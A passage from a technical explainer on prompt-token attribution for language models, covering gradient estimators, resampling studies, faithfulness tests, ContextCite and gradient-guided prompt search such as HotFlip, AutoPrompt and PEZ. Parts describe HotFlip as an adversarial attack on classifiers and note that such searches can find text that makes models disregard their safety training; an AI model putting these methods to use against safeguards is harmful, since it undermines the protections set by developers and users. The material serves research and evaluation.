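| Standard deviation | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Responses needed for a standard error of 0.05 | 60 | 9 |

The true expected outcome is usually unknown, so the average outcome of the sampled responses takes its place. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a training method that Sun and colleagues build on, uses this average and also divides by the standard deviation of the outcomes. If the average includes the response being scored, the estimate is on average 1 − 1/N times its proper size, where N is the number of responses. With four responses, that is three quarters. The factor is the same for every prompt token, so on average it doesn't change their ranking. Averaging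 only the outcomes of the other responses avoids the shrinkage.

Longer responses give noisier estimates, because the log-probability gradient is a sum over tokens and every token adds its own variation. Suppose the first word of a response is "Yes", "Yeah" or "No", and the 199 tokens that follow don't affect the outcome. If the log-probability gradient of each later token varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the estimate rises from 0.14 to 0.66, even with the baseline. Reaching a standard error of 0.05 then takes 176 responses instead of 9. Here we could drop the terms for the 199 later tokens, because they average to 0 once the first word has determined the outcome. When a model reasons at length and answers at the end, nearly every token comes before the answer, so we can drop few terms.

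*Back to Basics* (2024) argues that the noise isn't a practical concern when fine-tuning language models, because a pretrained model is a good starting point. That argument applies to training, where many updates on many prompts average out the noise. When computing attribution for one prompt, one can average only over responses to that prompt. The number of responses needed varies from case to case, but one can check a given number by splitting the responses into two halves and comparing the prompt token rankings computed from each.

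### Smooth substitutes for choosing a token

Another way to get a gradient is to replace the choice of token with a smooth function and backpropagate through the whole generation. Jang and colleagues do this with the Gumbel-softmax, which starts from the Gumbel-max trick but uses a softmax in place of argmax:

πₖ = exp((log pₖ + gₖ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here gₖ is the random number for token k, and the temperature τ determines how close the result is to a single token. Suppose the random numbers for "Yes", "Yeah" and "No" are 0.2, 1.0 and −0.3. Adding them to the log-probabilities gives −0.72, −0.20 and −1.50, so the Gumbel-max trick picks "Yeah". With τ = 1, the Gumbel-softmax gives a blend of 32% "Yes", 53% "Yeah" and 15% "No". With τ = 0.1, the blend is 99.4% "Yeah". The model's next input is the average of the three tokens' embeddings, weighted by these percentages. *Differentiable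 Scheduled Sampling for Credit Assignment* (2017) makes greedy decoding smooth with a similar blend that leaves out the random numbers.

The resulting gradient is biased (wrong even on average) because it is computed for a model that reads blends instead of tokens. Language models may also handle blends badly. *SofT-GRPO* (2025), which trains a language model to reason with Gumbel-softmax blends, uses a temperature of τ = 0.1 and reports that training collapsed at 0.25. The paper attributes the collapse to blends that lie outside the set of embeddings the model learned from. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

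A straight-through estimator feeds the actual sampled token to the next step, but in the backward pass it replaces the derivative of the choice with the derivative of the smooth probabilities. *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* (2026) explains that the average result is the gradient of a first-order approximation. The estimator replaces the difference in outcome between two tokens with a straight-line prediction, as HotFlip does when it predicts the effect of a swap. This prediction is exact only if the outcome changes linearly between the two tokens' embeddings.

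To see the size of the error, let z be the proportion of "No" in a blend. The outcome must be 1 at z = 0 and 0 at z = 1, but its values in between depend on how the network happens to process blends.

| Outcome for a blend | Average straight-through estimate | True gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − z | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 − z² | −0.06 | −0.1 |
| 1 − 3z² + 2z³ | 0 | −0.1 |

In the second row, the slope is 0 when the sampled token is "Yes" or "Yeah" and −2 when it is "No", so the average estimate is 0.3 × −2 × 0.1 = −0.06. The function in the third row levels off at both ends, as the output of a confident classifier often does, so every sample gives an estimate of 0. All three functions have the same value for every response the model can write.

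More accurate estimators exist, but they can't remove the bias entirely. ReinMax, a second-order version of straight-through, is exact for quadratic functions, so it would correct the second row but still give 0 in the third. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves that for common discrete distributions, no method that multiplies the outcome's derivative by a weight is exact for every smooth outcome.

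Lowering the temperature of the Gumbel-softmax reduces its bias but increases its variance, which *REBAR* (2017) says grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0. El Harzli and Cao derive the rate for a choice between two tokens. If the tokens are equally likely, the derivative of the blend with respect to the difference in logits averages about 0.25 at any low temperature, but its square averages about 1/(24τ). The standard deviation is therefore about 0.6 at τ = 0.1 and 2.0 at τ = 0.01. At the lower temperature, the derivative is almost 0 in most draws and as high as 25 in a few. These are the draws in which a small change would switch the token, so the smooth version has the same rare events as ordinary sampling.

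Biased gradients can still train networks well. Jang and colleagues trained a small network to predict the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half, and report a test loss of 59.0 with Gumbel-softmax, 61.8 with a straight-through estimator and 73.1 with the score-function method. But attribution uses the gradient itself, so the gradient's accuracy matters more than how well it trains a network. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (2019) compared estimates with exact gradients on problems small enough to compute both. Gumbel-softmax had much lower variance than the score-function methods but a larger average squared error. For explaining a language model's response, the score-function method is the safer choice when there is enough compute to draw the samples it needs. It also uses less memory per response than backpropagating through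 every generation step, because it only processes the finished text.

### Resampling from chosen points

Without using gradients, a researcher can test whether a piece of text affects the outcome by generating many responses with and without it and comparing the results. Two studies did this at points within a response to find out which of the model's own words determined its answer.

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for single tokens that change the answer. They started with one response from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. At each position, they took the ten most probable tokens, dropped any with a probability below 5%, and sampled 30 continuations from each of the rest. A second model, Gemini Flash, extracted the final answers. This took about a million tokens, or $2, per response, so they limited the study to about 30 questions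 from each of seven tasks.

One question required the model to identify an actress from her date of birth. At the start of the response, the most common answer across the samples was the correct one, Robin Tunney. The original response named Mia Sara at the 34th token, and almost every continuation from there gave the wrong answer. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last. A gradient computed by teacher forcing on this response would explain an answer that the model didn't usually give. In a maths problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

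Bigelow and colleagues summarised the results with a statistical test and a survival rate. They used the test to look for abrupt shifts in the distribution of answers along the original response. The survival rate is the estimated chance of sampling a response of that length without drawing a token that would greatly change the distribution. With two possible answers, "greatly" means by more than a shift from 50–50 to about 92–8.

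| Task | Responses with an abrupt shift | Average survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% | 0.30 |
| AQuA (maths) | 30% | 0.33 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 27% | 0.18 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 43% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA (several facts combined) | 32% | 0.26 |
| Story writing | 7% | 0.27 |

The coin-flip responses had no abrupt shifts but a low survival rate, because abrupt shifts depend on the tokens in the original response, while survival depends on alternatives the model might have drawn. Small risks also add up. If each of 100 tokens has a 2% chance of changing the outcome, the chance that none of them does is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

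The exact rates are uncertain. The paper's printed survival formula subtracts the product of the risks from 1, which would put nearly every rate close to 1, so the reported figures must come from a different calculation. Bigelow and colleagues also weighted each sampled continuation by its probability. Sampling already produces likely continuations more often, so this counts probability twice, and one very likely continuation can outweigh the other 29. The shifts may therefore look sharper than they are.

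Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled whole sentences instead of tokens. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on ten maths problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect response to each problem. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

1. Cut the response off just before a sentence and let the model continue from there 100 times.
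2. Do the same from just after the sentence.
3. From the first set, keep only the continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the final answers in the two sets.

Without step 3, a sentence could look unimportant because the model kept writing the same thing in other words. At these lengths, the procedure generates roughly 30 million tokens per response.

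Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had the most influence on the final answer, more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer at once, ranks calculations as most important. In one problem, the model had to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it wrote the 13th sentence, a plan to convert the number to decimal first. Resampling showed a sharp rise in the chance of the right answer, 19, at that sentence. Forcing an immediate answer did not reveal this rise, because the model hadn't done the conversion yet.

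Resampling measures a sentence's total influence. Bogdan and colleagues compared this with the sentence's direct influence, which they measured by blocking later tokens from attending to it. The two measures had an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Sampling noise explains some of the disagreement, and blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. The results on types of sentence come from one model and ten problems chosen because the model was uncertain about them, so they may not hold for easier problems. Like any test that changes one thing at a time, resampling can also miss a sentence's influence if the model would have produced the same content another way.

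The same procedure works for a word in the prompt, by sampling responses with and without it. If about 70% of responses are affirmative, 100 responses to each version give a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points for the difference, so only changes of about 13 points or more are clearly distinguishable from sampling noise. Testing every word of a 20-word prompt this way takes 2,100 responses. The score-function method gives estimates for all 20 words from the 100 responses to the original prompt, but it estimates the rate of change for small changes to the embeddings, and deleting a word is a large change. A reasonable compromise is to use the gradient to pick a few candidate words and use the remaining samples to test them.

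## Checking whether an attribution is right

An attribution method can rank the prompt's words in an order that looks sensible but has little to do with how the model reached its output. Most checks therefore measure faithfulness, which is how closely the scores match the effect that changing the prompt has on the output.

### Deletion and insertion

A deletion test removes tokens from the prompt, from highest to lowest attribution score, and recomputes the target score after each removal. The faster the target score falls, the better the ranking. An insertion test starts with every token removed and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the target score rise quickly.

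Suppose removing the words A, B, C and D lowers the log-probability of a response by 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and these effects add up. Deleting the words in that order gives total drops of 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.5, which average 3.0. The reverse order averages 1.4, and the mean over all possible orders is 2.2. Removing almost any words makes a response less likely, so an average drop of 3.0 means little until we compare it with the average for random orders.

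*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also uses two measures based on only the top k tokens. Comprehensiveness is the drop after removing those tokens, and sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain. For the top two words in the example, comprehensiveness is 3 and sufficiency is 0.5. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency.

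These tests check the order of the attribution scores but not their sizes. To check the sizes, one can remove random sets of tokens and compare each change in the target score with the change the attribution scores predict. The average squared difference between the two is called infidelity.

### Matching the test to the question

Nguyen's rule for all such tests is to change only the inputs that were eligible for attribution, keep everything else fixed, and rescore the same target on the original response. If a method scored only a source document, the test should leave the question and the generated prefix unchanged. Otherwise the result depends partly on tokens that the method could not have ranked.

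Generating a new response after each removal measures total influence, while rescoring the original response measures direct influence. Suppose we delete "1992" from the earlier example about Anna, who was born in the city that hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics. Rescoring "Mediterranean" after the original prefix may show almost no drop, because the prefix still contains "Barcelona". A new response might name Paris and the English Channel instead. A gradient taken with the prefix fixed measures direct influence, so rescoring is the right way to check it. Checking it against a new response would make a correct measurement look wrong.

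Regenerating the response is the right test for MExGen's text comparisons, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute from new responses.

### Rankings that beat random ones

Nguyen tested Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model on which its scores often failed to add up. He removed or restored 12 positions in order of their scores and compared the area under the resulting curve with the area for five random orders. The attribution ranking beat the random ones on 91% of target tokens under deletion and 78% under insertion, compared with about 50% for an uninformative ranking.

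The percentages measure how often a ranking wins, not by how much, so a ranking can win by placing one or two important tokens near the top. The test included tokens from both the prompt and the generated prefix, so the result supports the combined ranking, not the prompt-only ranking, which was noticeably different.

The completeness residual correlated only weakly with the ranking's advantage over random orders. It accounts for about 7% of the variation in rank under deletion and 5% under insertion, so a small residual is not enough reason to trust a ranking. The residual matters when someone uses the sizes of the scores, for example to say that a passage accounts for 40% of the change. Deletion and insertion tests are more useful for deciding which passage to edit first. This evidence comes from one method and 120 short answers by one model.

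### When either of two passages is enough

Deletion tests can mislead when a prompt states the same fact twice, as in the earlier two-input example. Suppose a prompt has five passages, and two of them, A and B, each contain the fact the model needs. The target score is 1 if A or B is present and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average target score over the five removals or restorations.

| Ranking | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
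|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| A, C, D, E, B | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| C, D, E, A, B | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both tests are needed to tell the three rankings apart. The second and third get the same result on deletion, although the second starts with a passage that is sufficient by itself. The first and second get the same result on insertion, although the second puts B last.

Leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time, gives A and B a score of 0 each. These scores are correct as a measure of whether the model needed A in particular, but badly misleading if someone takes them to mean that the model ignored both passages.

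### When the shortened prompt is not normal text

Removing "hosted" from "the city that hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics" leaves an ungrammatical phrase, so the probability of "Barcelona" may fall because the text is broken rather than because the model has lost information about the city. The Grad-ELLM test instead replaces the word with a zero embedding. This keeps the prompt the same length but, like a zero baseline, gives the model an unfamiliar input.

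Comparing the ranking with random orders corrects for part of this, since random deletions break sentences too. But a ranking that puts grammatically essential words first breaks more sentences than a random one, and can score better for that reason. Removing whole sentences does less damage but gives coarser scores. Replacing a word with a plausible alternative keeps the text fluent, but the result depends on the alternative. For example, changing "1992" to "1996" points the model to Atlanta, while changing it to "last" leaves the city open.

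### Planting the answer

Another kind of test hides the answer in a long prompt, so the experimenter knows in advance which passage is relevant and doesn't have to delete anything. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a sentence containing an invented password among unrelated text and asked for the password at the end. After checking that the model answered correctly, they measured the total share of the attribution that fell on the sentence, the question and the system prompt.

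| Method | Llama 2 7B, 1,000 tokens | Llama 2 7B, 4,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 1,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal score for every token | 7.5% | 1.9% | 7.2% | 0.7% |
| Gradient norm | 11.5% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 1.2% |
| Gradient-times-input | 12.2% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| TokenSHAP | 17.7% | 5.2% | 15.5% | 3.7% |
| AtMan | 19.9% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 3.1% |
| ABO | 41.8% | 18.8% | 45.3% | 15.4% |

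TokenSHAP estimates Shapley values, and AtMan perturbs the model's attention to each token. Both beat the two gradient methods in every column. ABO, Zhang and colleagues' own method, adds an adjustable bias to the attention each token receives, then optimises the biases to make the answer likely, with a penalty that keeps most of them small.

Part of what Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse on long prompts comes from the length itself. A prompt ten times as long has about ten times as many irrelevant tokens, and a little noise on each adds up. At 1,000 tokens, the gradient norm on Mistral put 1.4 times as much attribution on the relevant text as equal scores for every token would, and at 10,000 tokens it put 1.6 times as much. For TokenSHAP, the ratio rose from 2.2 to 5.2. Gradient-times-input on Llama 2 did get worse by this standard, and at 4,000 tokens it put less attribution on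 the relevant text than equal scores would.

A ranking can still be useful when most of the attribution is noise. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring 90% of tokens from long question-answering prompts and had Qwen3 14B answer again. Its accuracy was about 41% with either gradient method, 54% with AtMan and 65% with ABO, but only 4% when all tokens had equal scores. Because the model writes a new answer, this test measures whether the remaining text is enough to answer the question, not what the original answer depended on.

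The planted-answer test assumes that the unrelated text has no influence on the output. The model may respond to that text even though it doesn't need it, and a method that detected this effect would score lower. The measure also rewards concentrated scores, which ABO's penalty encourages. Zhang and colleagues' case for ABO is stronger if every older method does badly, though they have no obvious stake in whether gradients beat perturbation.

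### Randomising the model's weights

One sanity check is to replace the model's trained weights with random numbers and recompute the scores for the same prompt and response. If the ranking hardly changes, it must reflect something other than what the model learned, such as the positions of the words.

Gradient-times-input can fail this check if the experimenter randomises the layers but keeps the trained embeddings. A token with a long embedding tends to get a large score whatever the gradient is, so the sizes of the scores may still match those from the trained model while their signs become random. It therefore helps to compare the signed scores as well as their absolute values, and to repeat the check with several sets of random weights. Passing the check is weak evidence that an attribution is right, because a method can depend on the trained weights and still rank the words wrongly.

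### ContextCite

Instead of using removals only to check a gradient, one can compute the attribution scores from them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this in five steps:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random half or so of them, by giving each source an even chance of staying, and compute the probability p of the original response by teacher forcing.
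3. Convert p to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat this for 32 to 256 random removals, then fit a linear function that predicts the converted probability from which sources are present.
5. Use the weight of each source in that function as its attribution score.

The fit uses LASSO, a regression that penalises large weights and sets many to exactly 0. Because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, this works with fewer removals than there are sources. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same procedure to single tokens.

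ContextCite also handles some repetition. Suppose a response has a probability of 0.9 if at least one of two passages, A and B, is present and 0.1 if neither is. The converted values are 2.2 and −2.2. The value is always 2.2 with A present and averages 0 with A absent, and the same is true of B, so an ordinary linear fit gives each passage a weight of 2.2. LASSO would shrink both weights slightly. The fitted function correctly predicts a fall of 4.4 when both passages are removed, but wrongly predicts a fall of 2.2 when only one is removed.

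If five passages state the fact, a random removal has only a 1 in 32 chance of removing all five. With 32 random removals, there is a 36% chance that none removes all five, in which case all five passages would seem irrelevant.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With only 32 removals, it matched or beat gradient norms, attention weights, text similarity and leave-one-out. They measured the drop in log-probability after removing the top one, three or five sources, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual probabilities after random removals. In a separate experiment, they planted malicious instructions in the context, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

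The comparison favours ContextCite, because its scores come from fitting the same kind of removals that the tests use. The only gradient method tested was the norm, which has no sign. Gradient-times-input or Integrated Gradients would have made a fairer comparison. *AttriBoT* (2024), which approximates leave-one-out with less compute, reports a better trade-off between accuracy and speed than ContextCite. But it measures accuracy by agreement with leave-one-out, which gives redundant passages a score of 0. In both cases, the people who developed the winning method ran the comparison.

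At the speeds Liu and colleagues measured, 32 forward passes would take 2.2 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for one forward and one backward pass. However, the same 32 passes give the probability of every sentence in the response, so explaining another sentence only requires a new fit. ContextCite also works without access to the model's weights, as long as the provider returns log-probabilities for a response the user supplies.

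### Averaging over replacement tokens

Shilpika and colleagues avoid both broken sentences and masks by averaging over every token that could have stood in a given position. Their attribution score for a prompt token is

A = log [ p(r | prompt) / Σ_w B(w) p(r | prompt with w in that position) ]

Here r is the original response, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and B(w) is the probability of token w in that position given the rest of the prompt. A decoder-only model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so it doesn't give B(w) directly. By Bayes' rule, B(w) is the probability of w given the earlier tokens, times the probability of the later tokens given the earlier ones and w, divided by the sum of these products over the vocabulary.

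Suppose that only three years are possible in "the city that hosted the 1992 Summer Olympics", that each is one token, and that the response is "Barcelona".

| Year | Probability after the earlier words | Probability of the later words | Product | B | Probability of "Barcelona" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1996 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 2000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

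If the year were unknown, the model would give "Barcelona" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.46. The attribution score of "1992" is therefore log(0.9/0.46) = 0.67. A negative score would mean that the response is more likely on average when the token is unknown.

The score can't exceed −log B for the actual token (0.69 here), because the average always includes that token with weight B. If the rest of the prompt makes the token almost certain, B is close to 1 and the score is close to 0. If a prompt states the year twice, both mentions may therefore score near 0, as they do with leave-one-out. The method solves the problem of unnatural text but not that of redundant passages.

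It also takes far more computation than the other methods, because scoring every prompt token requires a forward pass for each possible single-token swap. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting it to the most probable tokens, but leave this for future work.

They compared the method with gradient-times-input, LIME, occlusion and two others on six models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. They report that it was usually better than the alternatives, or close to them, on infidelity, deletion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. This is weak evidence because the comparison used only seven prompts and the results come only from the method's developers.

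In one example, the researchers used the calculation to fix a prompt. Llama 3.2 1B gave a garbled answer to a prompt that began with the label "Passage", and the second half of that word had a negative score. The calculation indicated that an ending that would fit "Sentence" would suit the model better. When the researchers changed the label to "Sentence" and ran the model again, the answer was coherent, and the nonsense word "Passentence" also worked.

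### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that some attribution scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two functions are the sums of its scores for each function. The model itself doesn't have to be linear, but it must belong to a class flexible enough to contain functions with very different shapes, as neural networks do.

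For example, let the baseline be x = 0 and the real input x = 1, and compare the functions x and 3x − 2x². Both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, so completeness requires Integrated Gradients to give the input a score of 1 in both cases. But at x = 1 their slopes are +1 and −1, so a small increase in x raises the first output and lowers the second.

Anyone who has only the score must guess the same way for both functions. If they guess "raises" with probability q, they are right with probability q for the first function and 1 − q for the second. Averaged over the two functions, this is no better than a coin flip. The same problem arises in models with more inputs. The difference between the functions, 2x − 2x², is 0 at both ends of the path, so adding it to a larger model leaves every Integrated Gradients score unchanged but reverses the effect of a small change to x.

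The theorems show that such scores can fail, but not that they fail on every model. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures in trained networks that processed tables and images, not language. Nguyen points out that the theorems don't cover Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, because its scores there are not complete. But losing completeness doesn't make the scores any better at predicting the model's behaviour.

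The plain gradient is still reliable for small enough changes to the input, and in the example it gives the correct sign for both functions. Someone who has defined exactly what they want to know can instead change the input repeatedly and measure the output, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove can outperform SHAP and Integrated Gradients. For a language model, swapping even one token may be too large a change for the gradient to predict. The dependable way to find out whether a particular edit would make a response more likely is to make the edit and rescore the response.

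## Using gradients to rewrite the prompt

A prompt has too many possible edits to test them all, so search methods use the gradient to choose a few worth testing. The goal might be to make a model recall a fact, label film reviews correctly or answer in another language.

### A shortlist and a test

1. Choose a target score, such as the log-probability of the right answer averaged over some example questions. Add a few placeholder tokens to the prompt.
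2. Run the model forward and backward to get the gradient g at one placeholder.
3. Compute g · e′ for every token in the vocabulary, where e′ is the token's embedding, and shortlist the k tokens with the highest values.
4. Put each shortlisted token into the prompt in turn, run the model and record the actual target score.
5. Keep the best prompt, move to another position and repeat until the score stops improving.

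Step 3 uses the first-order replacement formula but omits the term for the current token, which is the same for every candidate and so doesn't affect their ranking.

Suppose the prompt is "What is a glacier?" followed by one placeholder, and the target score is the log-probability of a particular German answer. We shortlist three tokens.

| Candidate | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
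| Berlin | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| Deutsch | +2.0 | +1.7 |
| German | +1.9 | +1.5 |
| Dutch | +1.2 | not tested |
| table | −0.3 | not tested |

Going by the gradient alone, we would choose "Berlin", but the forward passes show that "Deutsch" is better. The formula's estimates are rough, and the highest of 50,000 is likely to be one whose error happens to be large and positive, so the top candidate usually does worse than predicted.

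Swaps also interact. Putting "German" at either of two positions might add 1.5, while putting it at both adds only 1.6, so the search changes one token at a time and recomputes the gradient after each change.

### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

HotFlip, the attack on text classifiers that introduced the gradient estimate for text, uses beam search to choose several edits. At each step, Ebrahimi and colleagues keep the b most promising edited texts, compute a new gradient for each, and add up the predicted gains along each sequence of edits. With b = 10 and five edits, this takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes. For a 200-character text and a 70-character alphabet, testing every edit at every step would take about 700,000 forward passes.

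The search fooled a news classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when success required the classifier to be 90% confident in the wrong label. It was far less successful when Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed it to swap only whole words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, since most swaps that change a model's output a lot are ones a careful human editor would never make. Under those rules, it fooled a sentiment classifier on just 2% of the sentences the classifier had labeled correctly.

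*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search to draw facts out of BERT, a model that fills in blanks. To find the kind of music a performer plays, for example, it gave BERT the performer's name, five or seven adjustable tokens and a blank. It ran a separate search for each of 41 such relations, with up to 1,000 known facts per relation. Each search used gradients from one batch of facts to shortlist tokens, then tested the shortlist on another batch, so a token was less likely to win by suiting a handful of examples. Proper nouns and the training answers were barred from the adjustable tokens so that the search couldn't write a common answer into the prompt.

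With the prompts found by the search, BERT's first choice was right for 43.3% of the test facts. The best earlier single prompts, which other researchers had mined from Wikipedia and paraphrased, reached 34.1%, and handwritten prompts reached 31.1%. The effect varied widely between relations. For the music question, accuracy rose from under 1% with the handwritten prompt to 55%. For "is the capital of", it fell from 74% to 40%, because the handwritten prompt already worked well and the search found nothing as good.

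Shin and colleagues take the overall gain as evidence that BERT contains more facts than earlier tests had found. They acknowledge, though, that when one answer dominates the training data, their prompts often just make that answer more likely, which may account for some of the gain. If many of the performers played jazz, a prompt that favoured "jazz" for everyone would score well even if BERT recalled nothing about any of them. They also describe the search as sometimes brittle because it is greedy. It stops when no single swap helps, even if changing two tokens together would.

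### Soft prompts

Instead of choosing tokens, we can add a soft prompt, which is a set of vectors, to the model's input and adjust it by gradient descent while the weights stay fixed. For example, if we add 20 vectors with 2,000 entries each, there are 40,000 numbers to adjust, and any small change to them still gives a valid input. But the result isn't text, so nobody can type it into a chat window, and a model with different embeddings can't use it.

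An obvious way to turn a soft prompt into text is to project it, replacing each vector with the nearest token embedding, but this can remove the prompt's effect. In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, Akar (2026) reports that soft prompts made two small models answer English questions in German 97% and 93% of the time. After projection, the prompts produced no German answers.

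The tokens nearest to a soft prompt's vectors can be a very poor guide to the task it performs. In *Prompt Waywardness*, Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) trained soft prompts for five classification tasks on GPT-2 Large, with a penalty that pulled the vectors towards the embeddings of an irrelevant text. They tried 62 such texts, some instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences. On average, the nearest tokens matched about 94% of the chosen text, yet accuracy was less than 2% lower than for soft prompts trained without the penalty. On film reviews, the penalty lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 91.9%.

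A soft prompt that classifies reviews can therefore be close, in embedding space, to an instruction for a different task. Its nearest tokens don't explain how it works, and we have no reason to expect them to work in its place. Khashabi and colleagues found that such mismatches were easier to produce with larger models.

### PEZ

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduces PEZ, a method that projects during the optimisation as well as at the end. PEZ stores a soft prompt but never runs the model on it. At each step, it projects the stored vectors to real tokens, computes the gradient at those tokens, and applies that gradient to the stored vectors.

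A one-dimensional example shows why it helps to store the vectors. Suppose token A is at 0, token B is at 1, and the gradient at A moves the vector up by 0.2 per step. If we replaced the vector with the nearest token after every step, it would return to 0 each time. PEZ lets the steps accumulate, so the vector moves to 0.2, 0.4 and then 0.6, where B is nearer, and the next forward pass uses B. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, with no shortlist to test, but PEZ doesn't check B before switching to it.

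Wen and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to find prompts for classifying film reviews, then tried the five best prompts on other models. The table gives accuracy in percent. FluentPrompt is an older method that projects the vectors after every step and adds random noise to keep them from getting stuck.

| Prompt | GPT-2 Large | GPT-2 XL | T5-LM-XL | OPT 2.7B | OPT 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template only | 80.8 | 73.9 | 52.8 | 72.5 | 58.7 |
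| FluentPrompt | 88.3 | 78.5 | 55.6 | 70.4 | 61.7 |
| PEZ | 88.1 | 79.7 | 63.3 | 77.2 | 72.4 |
| Soft prompt | 93.4 | – | – | – | – |

On the model that produced the prompts, restricting the search to real tokens lowers the score by about five points, and PEZ is no better than FluentPrompt. PEZ has an advantage when the prompts are transferred to other models, but the gains are uneven. They range from 4.7 to 13.7 points over the template, with standard errors of 2 to 4 points, and only those on T5 and the larger OPT model are clearly larger than the noise. FluentPrompt's prompts did slightly worse than the bare template on OPT 2.7B. Wen and colleagues also compared PEZ with a version of AutoPrompt that saves compute by leaving out the forward-pass test, so their results don't show whether PEZ beats a search that tests its shortlist.

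### Why the prompts are unreadable

AutoPrompt's best sentiment prompt for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, put the words "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" between the review and the blank. With this prompt, RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% with a handwritten prompt.

The target score depends only on the output, not on whether the prompt is readable. Five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 3 × 10²³ sequences, nearly all of them gibberish, so even if a sensible phrase would work, the search will probably find a nonsensical one first. Wen and colleagues added a penalty for improbable text, with a weight of 0.003 against 0.997 for the task. The penalty improved transfer, but the prompts were still not coherent English. A heavier penalty would make them more readable but leave less room to improve the task score.

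Gibberish prompts are hard for a person to check, which matters because gradient-based searches can also find text that makes models disregard their safety training.

### A fixed text is not a behaviour

These methods suit facts and class labels because each has one right answer whose log-probability we can raise. An instruction like "Answer in German" has no single right answer, so a common workaround is to pick one German opening, such as "Hier ist meine Antwort auf Deutsch:" ("Here is my answer in German:"), and search for prompt tokens that make it likely under teacher forcing.

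That score can improve a lot without changing what the model writes. Raising the opening's log-probability from −20 to −10 makes it about 22,000 times as likely, but its probability is still only about 0.00005. The score also leaves out the many German answers that begin differently and everything after the opening, so a prompt could score well even if the model announced a German answer and then continued in English.

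A search could target the behaviour directly by differentiating the expected outcome, here the probability that the response is in German. But each usable gradient takes many sampled responses, and the search needs a new gradient after every swap. Two recent methods are designed to provide a better target that needs less sampling.

### GReaTer

When a model reasons before it answers, we may know the right answer but not the reasoning that should precede it. Scoring the answer immediately after the question would measure how well the model answers without thinking. Das, Kamoi and colleagues (2024), in *GREATER*, let the model write its own reasoning first. Their method, GReaTer, improves one prompt token at a time:

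1. Ask the model which tokens could plausibly come next after a sample question and the prompt so far. Do this for several questions and keep the tokens that appear on every list.
2. Let the model reason about each training question with the current prompt.
3. Append a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is" and compute the log-probability of the correct answer.
4. Backpropagate through the reasoning to the prompt, and use the gradient to rank the candidates from step 1.
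5. Test the top three with forward passes on the training questions, and keep the best.

The candidates in step 1 come from the model's predictions, so the prompt stays close to ordinary language. This also limits the search to prompts the model might have written.

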